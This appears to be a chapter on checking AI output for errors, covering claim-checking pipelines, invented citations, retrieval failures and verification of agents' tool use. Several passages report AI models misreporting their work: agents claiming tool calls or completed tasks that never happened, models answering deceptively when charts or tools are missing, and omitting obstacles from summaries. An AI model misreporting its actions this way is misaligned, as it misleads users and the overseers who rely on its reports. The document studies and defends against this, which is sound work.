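### From a draft to a verdict

Suppose the traffic note continues: "The 2019 article measured axle loads on the bridge. It found that heavy lorries caused most of the wear, which is worrying." A checking system would handle this in five steps:

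1. Split the text into single claims. The second sentence contains a finding about lorries, which a document could settle, and an opinion, which no document could. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating everything as checkable can unfairly penalise a model for examples and hypotheticals.
2. Restore missing context. "It found that heavy lorries caused most of the wear" is useless as a query, so the system replaces "It" with the article's title and names the bridge.
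3. Search for evidence, and search again with a different query if the first results don't settle the claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
5. Correct a contradicted claim from the evidence. Delete a claim that has no support, or tell the reader that it is unverified. Then check the new wording, because a model wrote that too.

Some systems restore a sentence's context before splitting it into claims. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model do this after picking out a sentence with something checkable in it. If the surrounding text doesn't settle what the sentence refers to, the model stops and reports that.

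Restoring context can also change the claim. *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitting methods and found that VeriScore, a widely used one, produced the highest share of claims that stand on their own, but that fewer of its claims followed from the original text. If the system adds the wrong bridge to the sentence about lorries, it may find strong evidence for a claim that isn't in the note.

Claims are hardest to judge when the search finds nothing relevant. Su and colleagues give two examples in which the judge had to choose a verdict anyway. A model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*, and the judge called it a hallucination. Another answer credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to the wrong composers, and the judge accepted it. When given the right passage, the judge got both right. A checker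 therefore needs an explicit "not enough information" verdict.

When a search finds no evidence about a claim, how much that counts against the claim depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and the search finds no evidence about 80 percent of the false ones. If it finds none for only 10 percent of the true ones, a claim without evidence has an 11 percent chance of being true, and deleting all such claims is sensible. For obscure subjects, the search might find no evidence about 60 percent of the true claims. The chance is then 43 percent, and deleting every claim without evidence would remove many correct ones.

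### FActScore, SAFE and a successor

Two systems set the pattern for this kind of checking. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and compares them with a chosen source such as Wikipedia. The score for a text is

f = (facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the text)

Dhuliawala and colleagues used this score for the biographies in their chain-of-verification experiments. It measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less or declining more often. It also weights every fact equally. A note with 19 correct details and one invented journal article scores 95 percent, even if the article is the only thing the client relies on. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists two further assumptions, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact and that parts of the source don't conflict. These assumptions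 roughly hold for Wikipedia biographies but not for the open web.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks claims against Google search results instead of a fixed source. For each claim, a language model writes a query, reads the results, writes another query, and gives its verdict after five searches. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* and compared its verdicts with those of paid human raters on about 16,000 facts. SAFE and the raters agreed on 72 percent. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the raters, which is a generous assumption, it was right about 93 percent of the time overall.

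SAFE checks claims against only the snippets that a search engine shows under each link. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or a later section of a paper. SAFE may then reject a true claim because the supporting passage never appeared, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seemed to match.

Their own checker reads full texts. A language model plans up to five rounds of searching and stops early once it has enough evidence. In each round, the software retrieves five search results and typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF. It keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all. A model judges separately whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the model can't decide, the claim goes to another model that can search the web itself.

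To test the checker, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours judging more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the students' joint verdicts, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
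| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

In the last column, SAFE and the new checker differ by about seven of the 120 claims, so the ranking is tentative. The more informative result is that all three automatic checkers match people at judging whether a source exists but do worse than people at judging whether it supports the claim.

Other designs try to save money on searches. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), *FaStFact* first uses a model's confidence to settle some claims and searches only for the rest. Confidence is an internal check, so a self-consistent error could pass without a search.

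### Does the 2019 article exist?

The invented article in the traffic note raises two questions, and whether it exists is by far the easier to answer. An operator can search for its title in a bibliographic database, compare the authors, journal and year, and follow its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles.

A confabulated citation often nearly matches a real paper. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes one that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found to his own work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A check that only searched for similar titles could have accepted the citation.

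A citation can contain errors and still refer to a real work, so not every discrepancy is a fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 43 percent of GPT-3.5's citations to real works, and 24 percent of GPT-4's, had substantive errors such as a wrong volume or page number. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) therefore count a citation as hallucinated only if no such work exists or the author list is substantially wrong. Similarly, a dead web link may have pointed to a real page that has since disappeared. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, can help distinguish a link that once worked from one that never did.

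### An audit of 111 million references

The largest study of invented citations, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Their software looked up each title in a combined index of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and compared it with the 20 most similar records. Two titles matched if, for example, they differed by at most three characters or one began or ended with the other. This step matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar. The audit left out references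 that give no title, which made up 18.2 percent of the data.

Some real works still fail to match, perhaps because a journal isn't in English or the software garbled a title. The researchers handled this by comparing each month with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while holding the mix of cited journals constant. They count only the excess:

invented references in a month = all references that month × rise in the unmatched rate since November 2022

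By August 2025 the rise was 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. That comes to about 12,700 invented references that month. The data end in August, so the researchers fitted an exponential curve to project the last four months and arrived at a total of 146,932 for 2025. The matching rules are lenient, however, and the researchers consider the estimate conservative.

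The method counts invented references in bulk and can't convict any single one. The chance that a particular unmatched reference is invented is

p = rise / (rise + baseline)

If 0.2 percent of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 0.6 percent fail now, the estimate would attribute the 0.4-point rise to fabrication, making two-thirds of the unmatched references fabricated and one-third real. To test their estimates, Zhao and colleagues had students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of four collections. For all four, the estimated share was within the margin of error of the students' results. When someone runs a similar lookup on a draft, a failed match is a reason to look further.

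Invented references mostly appear one or two at a time, mixed in with real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than a tenth, failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed to match rose by only 0.1 points. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found the same pattern at computational linguistics conferences, where the number of papers with invented citations rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Spot checks often miss them. If 2 of a paper's 50 references are invented, checking 5 at random will miss both about 81 percent of the time, whereas looking up all 50 automatically takes little effort.

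Ordinary editorial review misses most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints containing invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of those references were still in the published version.

### Does the article say what the note claims?

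Even if the 2019 article is real, the note could be wrong about it. Fan and colleagues give an example involving SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper, with the correct details. But according to that paper, the answers to SimpleQA questions should not change over time. A citation check would pass the model's sentence, and so would most readers, because the source is real and on the right subject.

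To check the load figures, someone has to open the article, find the table, and confirm that it gives the same figures for the same road and year, in the same units. An article can discuss loads on the bridge without supporting the figures. An abstract or search snippet is rarely enough to tell. Zhao and colleagues' audit doesn't count real citations that don't support the sentence, though they think these are more common than invented ones.

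In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. These tools retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. The paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, counts an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong or cites a source that doesn't support it. By that standard, each tool hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of the questions. Retrieving from a trusted legal database should make invented cases rare, but an answer can still cite a real case that doesn't support it.

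Those products have surely changed since 2024. HalluHard, a newer test, takes most of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford set but gives them to general-purpose models instead of the legal tools. Its overall results, across legal, medical, research and coding questions, suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

### How retrieved documents mislead a model

Retrieval can make a model answer a question it would otherwise have declined. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer them. Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions without any passages and 66.1 percent with insufficient ones. Text on the right subject seems to make the model act as though it has the answer. This is a serious problem for retrieval systems, because a search engine nearly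 always returns something.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a more recent test on live news. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, researchers asked six models with web search, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about BBC reports in six languages. Wrong answers were again more likely when the documents lacked the necessary facts. They were also more likely when the question contained a mistake, such as a wrong name. If a user asks why a bridge closed in May when it never closed, a search may well return articles about another closure, which the assistant could mistake for an answer.

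A model may not use the answer even when the retrieved passage contains it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for a different name. The models often gave the original name, which they had learned in training, instead of the one in the passage. Training them on such altered passages reduced the problem. These models were small by today's standards, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is now. The failure matters most for facts that change, since an assistant could retrieve this week's interest rate and still report last year's.

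The opposite failure is well documented in stronger models. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six leading models of the time more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, along with documents that they had altered to contain errors. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60 percent of the time. They did so more often when they had been unsure of their answer. They did so less often when the document's figure was wildly wrong, so misprinting 1932 as 1923 is more likely to mislead a model than misprinting it as 1392.

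Neither failure has a simple fix, because an instruction to trust the documents makes one less likely and the other more likely. An operator can detect the conflict by asking the question once with the document and once without it. If the answers differ, one of them is wrong or out of date, and the operator can ask a person or check another source to find out which.

A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if nobody has ever found the work itself. In their citation audit, Zhao and colleagues measured a steep increase since 2024 in entries that appear only as citations and match no real publication. An assistant that looks up its invented 2019 article could therefore find a listing for it, because someone who relied on a similar assistant had cited the same article in another paper. The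 researchers guarded against this by requiring at least three mentions, which will work less well as the inventions spread. They also note that developers train language models on papers containing these citations, so future models may learn the invented titles as facts. A check should end at the article itself or its publisher's page, not at a record that someone cited it.

### The same model with and without search

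HalluHard gives the clearest comparison. It has 950 opening questions, each followed by two more from a model playing the user, and it requires the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims. For the legal, medical and research questions, its score is the share of claims that fail because the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, failed on about 60 percent without web search and about 30 percent with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on 38.2 percent with search.

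These rates are far higher than a typical user would see, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose niche subjects and counted a correct statement with a bad citation as a failure. The citation rule heavily penalizes a model without search, which has to recall its references from memory. Some of the improvement from 60 to 30 percent therefore reflects better citations rather than better facts. Errors also became more frequent later in the conversations, as models built on their own earlier mistakes.

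Search helps much more with easy questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 percent on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. GPT-5 started at 49 percent in the experiment where Kalai and colleagues withheld conflicting answers. The two tests probably used different settings, but search must account for most of a gap that large. Each SimpleQA question can be answered with one short fact that some web page states outright, while HalluHard questions require explanations that draw on long documents. The HalluHard task is closer to an assistant's work in drafting a client's note.

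Newer models have almost certainly improved on these numbers, though their developers often report different measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, when it had to answer from memory, declined less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* finds that models score much better on the benchmark's search tasks than on its memory tasks, but the two sets of tasks use different questions.

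Published rates also depend on the settings used to measure them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of Astra that the scores are the maximum at any effort level. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. An operator who runs the model at a lower effort level to save money should expect a different rate, and can only find it by testing.

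Search can also be unavailable without the reader knowing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often their final messages didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. Readers can't tell from such an answer that it came from memory, and they need the trace to confirm that the model fetched a page.

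### Documents compared with internal checks

Documents can be missing or wrong, so checking against them isn't obviously better than using internal checks. Su and colleagues compared the two approaches in December 2025. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answer six sets of factual questions, and a larger model graded the answers against the correct ones. Human reviewers agreed with at least 97 percent of the grades they reviewed. The researchers then ran 13 internal checks and 4 document checks on the same answers. The document checks retrieved their evidence from Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of the best check of each kind.

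| Questions | Llama: internal | Llama: documents | Qwen: internal | Qwen: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| General knowledge (NQ-Open) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Facts about named subjects (PopQA) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Comparing two things (HotpotQA) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Comparing two things (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
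| Linking two facts (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Internal checks do better in seven of the twelve comparisons, but the setup favours them. The best of 13 internal methods will tend to beat the best of 4 document checks by luck alone. An operator has to choose a method before seeing the results, and no internal method won consistently. The document checks also used a simple keyword search of one encyclopedia, which is far weaker than the full-text checker in HalluHard. Semantic entropy never exceeded 0.55 here, although Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.790, so this version may not have been a fair test of it.

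The two kinds of check make different mistakes. When one check got an answer wrong, a check of the other kind got it right 63 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent for another check of the same kind. Document checks failed when the search missed the relevant page. Internal checks raised false alarms when a model had the right answer but could have phrased it in many ways. One internal check flagged the correct answer that John Ford directed the 1939 western *Stagecoach*, apparently because the model gave it in a long sentence.

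Su and colleagues used this difference to build a simple system. It accepts the document check's result when the evidence supports or contradicts the answer, and uses the model's own uncertainty only when the evidence does neither. The combination beat both of its parts in nine of the twelve comparisons. It did worst on Qwen's answers to questions that link two facts, where its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, while a probe on the model's activations reached 0.72.

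## Checking by running tools and reading sensors

A document records what somebody wrote earlier, so it can't show whether a traffic counter missed any readings this week. Querying the counter can. Software agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools over many steps, get such results in a loop:

1. The model writes a request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a query for counter 14 from Monday to Sunday.
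2. The software around the model runs the tool.
3. The software adds the result to the model's context.
4. The model reads the result, then writes another request, a revised draft or a final answer.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write each step as

c = (n, a, r, i)

Here n is the tool's name, a its arguments, r the result and i the step's position in the run. The model writes n and a, but r comes from the tool, so the loop can serve as a check. The model also writes the final answer, which can still misreport r or mention a result that no tool returned.

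### Revising after a result

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for the loop with a method called *CRITIC*. ChatGPT drafted an answer, tested it with a tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, wrote a critique based on the result, and revised the draft. Its average score rose by 7.7 points on three sets of questions and by 7.0 points on three sets of mathematics problems. Without the tools, the model's critiques of its own work brought smaller gains and sometimes lowered the score. An error message from Python identifies the line that failed, so the model doesn't have to guess where the mistake is, as it would if it reviewed the code without running it.

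Elkoussy and Perez tested seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. Their software checked each call against rules about the order and arguments of calls before running it. In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Five of the seven models then followed the rules better, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven models, because a model can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended.

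The same rules worked much better as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined rule-following, correct answers and closeness to a correct run. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on types of procedure it had not trained on.

How a model reacts to a failed call also matters. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in replicas of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Runs tended to score higher when the model looked up the correct value after an error, and lower when it repeated the failed call unchanged. Harder tasks may cause both the repetition and the low scores, so this doesn't prove that repetition lowers scores.

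Models that had the service's documentation recovered from 54.8 percent of execution errors, such as code that failed to run. But no run succeeded when the model chose an operation that didn't exist or didn't suit the task. An error message often contains enough information to fix a request, but it seldom shows that the approach is wrong.

### What each kind of result can settle

**Calculations.** According to the traffic note, a 15 percent rise on 2,480 vehicles a day gives 2,852. Software can confirm that 2,480 × 1.15 is 2,852, but not that this was the right calculation. If 2,480 already includes the rise, the note should give the earlier count, which is 2,480 / 1.15, or about 2,157. If traffic rose by 15 percent in each of two years, the result is 2,480 × 1.15², or about 3,280. A calculator evaluates all three expressions correctly, so a reviewer should also compare the expression in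 the trace with the sentence in the note.

**Program tests.** Suppose the assistant writes a script that removes duplicate readings from the counter's data. A test runs the script on ten readings, two of them duplicates, and passes if eight remain. If the test fails, either the script or the test has a mistake. If it passes, the script returns the right number of readings for that input, but it could still fail on others. If a bug affects 5 percent of inputs, ten tests on randomly chosen inputs will all miss it about 60 percent of the time.

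The test needs checking too, which an operator can do by deleting the line that removes duplicates and running the test again. If the test still passes, it doesn't check that line.

**Proofs.** A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so the result covers all cases of the formal statement, not only the ones someone thought to test. It verifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this matches the claim in ordinary language. Suppose the claim is that traffic lights never show green to two crossing roads at the same time. If the formal version describes only the daytime programme, the proof can be valid even though the lights conflict at night. The person should also confirm that the proof contains no unfinished steps or extra assumptions.

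A database lookup shows whether a record exists and what it contains, but an empty result can be misleading. If the assistant searches for gaps at counter 41 instead of counter 14, the database may return nothing, just as it would if counter 14 had no gaps. The assistant can check the query by running it on a week when counter 14 is known to have had a gap. If that also returns nothing, the query is wrong.

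Programs often rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. Models sometimes invent package names, and looking up a name in the registry shows whether it exists. The lookup doesn't show that the package does what the program needs or that it is safe. An attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it and upload malicious code. The operator should therefore check who published the package and how long it has existed before installing it.

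### Cameras and success detectors

A robot can check its work by looking at the result. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), Huang, Xia and colleagues had a language model plan the steps of tabletop and kitchen tasks, while other software moved the robot. A success detector reported whether each step had worked, and in some versions another system listed the objects in view. The model received this feedback as text in its context. If the robot failed to pick up a can, the model could order another attempt, whereas a planner without feedback would continue as if the robot were holding it. Robots with feedback completed more of their instructions, including when people deliberately disturbed the scene.

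Detecting and retrying failed steps can more than double a robot's success rate on a task. Suppose a task has five steps and each works 80 percent of the time. Without feedback, the whole task succeeds 33 percent of the time. If a detector catches 90 percent of failures and the robot retries each of those once, every step works 94.4 percent of the time and the task succeeds 75 percent of the time. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that false alarms do no harm. The robot will report any failure the detector misses as a success.

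Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, splits the work between two models. One plans the task, follows its progress through the cameras and judges whether each step has succeeded. The other turns the first model's instructions into movements. Because the same model plans and judges, it may repeat its planning mistakes when it checks the result. If it mistakes the wrong cup for the one the user asked for, it may also confirm that the robot has fetched the right one.

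A camera image depends on the scene, but a model has to interpret the image to produce a sentence such as "the can is in the bin", and it can confabulate that sentence even when the camera works perfectly. If the system keeps the image, a person or a different model can check the sentence against it.

### Invented tool results

Pysklo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false claims that agents make about their tool use. In an *action hallucination*, the agent claims an action that doesn't appear in the trace, as when the assistant writes "I checked the traffic counter" without sending a query. In an *outcome hallucination*, the agent claims to have completed a task despite evidence that it didn't, as when the assistant sends a query, gets an error and announces that the check is complete.

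One of their runs contains both. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create a "hub", a type of shared collection in the file service Box, and to add eight files to it. Box had introduced hubs only recently, and the model hadn't received the documentation for them. It tried to add a file to an older kind of collection and got a response full of empty fields. It then listed the existing collections and found only "Favorites". In its final message, it nevertheless claimed that it had created the hub, added all eight files and verified the result. With the documentation, the same model created the hub, added the files and listed the hub's contents to confirm they were there.

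A model judge found some form of hallucination in 36.8 percent of 3,955 runs. The rate ranged from 12.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Hallucinations here also include errors about what a service can do, so the share of runs with a false report of success is probably lower. Hallucinations were 21.2 percentage points less common when the models had the relevant documentation, so missing information about how to do the task may cause many of them.

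Some invented details cause errors when a model passes them to a tool. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation and received its identifier, but used a different, invented identifier two steps later. The Slack replica returned an error indicating that no such channel existed. An invented number in a note to a client triggers no error, so it goes unnoticed unless someone compares it with the trace.

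*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool errors by what went wrong with the call. The agent may skip a call the task needs, give a tool the wrong arguments, run conflicting calls at the same time, or use a tool the task doesn't need. A wrong argument is especially easy to overlook. If the assistant queries counter 41, the trace contains a real call and a real result, and only the counter's number shows that they concern the wrong road.

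### Missing images and broken tools

A model can also describe an input it never received. OpenAI tested for this in its GPT-5 system card by removing the charts from a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 gave a deceptive response 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whatever the cause.

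OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations. The company disabled tools, made them return error codes or removed important content from requests, and then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The improvement did not carry over fully to later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of deceptive responses reported in the two documents.

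| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, flexible answer format | 87 | 9 | 34.1 | 54 |
| Missing chart, strict answer format | Not separated | Not separated | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Every call to the browsing tool fails | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Coding task that can't be done | 47 | 17 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

The later document measures whether the model tries to answer a question when the chart is missing, which may be stricter than the earlier document's measure. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 is therefore more reliable than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1.

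The strict format required answers such as a single integer, which left no room to mention the missing chart. GPT-5.2 usually followed the format and made up a number. An operator who needs a fixed format should include a permitted value for "input missing". That won't solve the whole problem, because GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer 54 percent of the time when the format was flexible.

These tests deliberately create the conditions for failure. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitor flagged 1.6 percent of GPT-5.2's responses, down from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1. It flags, among other things, false statements about which tools the model ran and what they returned. The monitor checks the model's reasoning, and it makes mistakes. On an internal test for the GPT-5 system card, it caught 84 percent of deceptive conversations, and 81 percent of its warnings were correct.

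Newer models still leave out failures. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A summary can leave out an obstacle without containing a false sentence. If the assistant summarises "the traffic data" without mentioning that Thursday's file was missing, every figure can still match its source.

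The surrounding software can catch many of these cases without any model. It can check whether a message has an image attached, whether a file opened and whether a tool returned an error. It can stop a request that refers to an image when none is attached. It can also add a line such as "Thursday's file did not open" to the final message, whatever the model writes.

### A signed receipt for the counter query

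Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks an agent's claims against a record the model can't forge. For the claim "I checked the traffic counter and it shows no gaps this week", it would work as follows:

1. The assistant requests a query of counter 14 for the week. The surrounding software runs the query.
2. The software writes a receipt. It contains a unique number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. It also contains a *hash* of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and even a small change to the data gives a different code.
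3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key.
4. The model receives the counter's data and the receipt number, but not the key. Its instructions require it to label each factual claim in its answer with a type of source and the number of the receipt that supports it.
5. The software looks up each receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the counts and facts in the answer with those in the receipt.
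6. The user sees the answer with a level of trust marked on each claim or paragraph.

The signature is

s = HMAC(key, receipt number | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with data to produce a code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a new or altered receipt.

If the session contains no receipt for the counter, the claim "I checked" is false. If the receipt is for counter 41, the claim concerns the wrong road. To test "no gaps", the software needs the number of readings in a complete record. A counter that reports every 15 minutes should produce 4 × 24 × 7 = 672 readings in a week. If the receipt records 660, three hours of data (12 readings) are missing, and the software should flag the sentence.

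This last comparison has to be set up separately for each tool. Basu's general rule is to check a claim that something is absent by confirming that the tool returned zero results. For a claim that there were no gaps, that works if the query asks for a list of gaps. If the query asks for readings, zero results means the counter recorded nothing all week, so the rule would accept the claim when it is most wrong.

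The published formula also leaves the number of results and the key facts out of the signature, although Basu's text describes the number as protected. Someone who could edit the log could therefore change 660 to 672 without invalidating the signature. A developer can prevent this by signing every field, or by storing the raw output, confirming that it matches the signed hash, and recounting the readings.

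If the software stores the receipts where the model can't write to them, checking for a receipt is enough to expose an invented call. The signature matters when the agent can edit files on the machine that holds the log, or when the log passes through other systems before anyone reads it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few reported logs that reveal tampering.

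### How many false claims receipts catch

Basu tested the system on 1,800 agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Six hundred were sound, and Basu inserted an error into each of the other 1,200, using six types of error 200 times each. The table compares receipts with asking the model the same question twice and flagging claims that differ.

| Inserted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by asking twice |
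|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Another fact that differs from the tool's output | 89.1% | 41% |
| An inference presented as the tool's output | 82.3% | 55% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool found something | 91.3% | 35% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

The receipt system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound responses, and asking twice flagged 12 percent. The receipts added about 12 milliseconds per response, while the second answer added 3 to 5 seconds. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the rates for the six types, which are equally common, average 87 percent, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

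The test also favours receipts because Basu simulated an invented tool call by inserting a reference to a call number that didn't exist, which is what the software looks for. A real assistant might write "I checked the traffic counter" and give no number. The software would then have to recognise that the sentence claims a tool call and work out which tool it means. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

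False alarms would be common. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 notes claim a tool call that never happened. At Basu's rates, the system would catch about 47 of them but also flag about 38 of the other 950, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. Checking the trace usually shows within a few seconds whether a warning is correct.

The model has to add the labels in step 4 itself. About 92 percent of responses from Claude included them, compared with 88 percent from GPT-4 and 85 percent from open models. If a response has no labels, the software treats all of it as unsupported, although it can still detect invented calls and wrong counts. If a model labels its guesses as tool output, some of them can pass the check.

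Receipts also require control over the software that runs the tools. An operator who uses another company's agent may see only its final report. Basu suggests then opening every web address in the report, repeating the calculations, looking for impossible dates and comparing important figures with an independent source. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds and can show that a figure is right, but not how the agent got it.

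### Rules that cover the whole trace

A receipt supports one claim at a time. Elkoussy and Perez propose a rule for the whole answer, that every entity in it must appear in the output of some tool:

for every e in ent(answer), e is in out(trace)

Here ent(answer) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(trace) is the set of those returned by the tools. The paper's example is a question about a program's code. In one run, the agent searches the files, reads one and answers. In another, it gives the same answer from memory without opening any file. The rule passes only the first run, while a test that checks only the answer passes both.

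The rule would flag the invented journal article in the traffic note unless a tool had returned its title. It would also flag 1932, the correct year of the bridge's opening, if the assistant had written it from memory. It would accept 2,852 only if the assistant had used a tool for the calculation, and it might reject "about 2,500", which is 2,480 rounded. An operator would also have to allow names and figures that the client supplied, because those needn't appear in any tool's output.

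The rule's biggest weakness is that many false sentences contain no checkable entity. "It shows no gaps this week" has no name, path or number, so the rule passes it automatically. The rule also passes sentences that connect real entities wrongly. If a tool returned 1,300 northbound vehicles and 1,180 southbound ones, a note that swaps the figures still passes.

Other rules can partly address this weakness. Elkoussy and Perez's language can require a call with particular arguments, or require one event to come before another. An operator could require a query of counter 14 for the current week before any message describing the counter's data. The software can enforce some rules during the run by blocking a call that would break them. Others, such as "close every file that you open", can only be checked at the end, because until then the agent could still comply.

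When an agent changes something, the operator can also compare the system before and after. Pysklo and colleagues do this by copying the full set of records at both times and computing

added = records in the second copy but not the first

removed = records in the first copy but not the second

changed = records with the same identifier but different contents

A run passes only if it makes the required changes and no others. The false report about the Box hub fails because the second copy of the database contains no new hub. The comparison also catches an agent that does what the user asked but deletes an unrelated file. The comparison can't confirm that the assistant read the traffic counter, because reading changes nothing. An operator of a live service usually can't copy the whole database, but can request the new record after the agent reports creating it.

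Asking a language model to find the error in a trace is much less reliable. Liu and colleagues gave 13 models 693 agent runs and asked which step was responsible for any wrong answer, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding it in 41.1 percent of the faulty runs. For tool errors, the five commercial models averaged 11.6 percent, not much better than the 7.2 percent expected from guessing.

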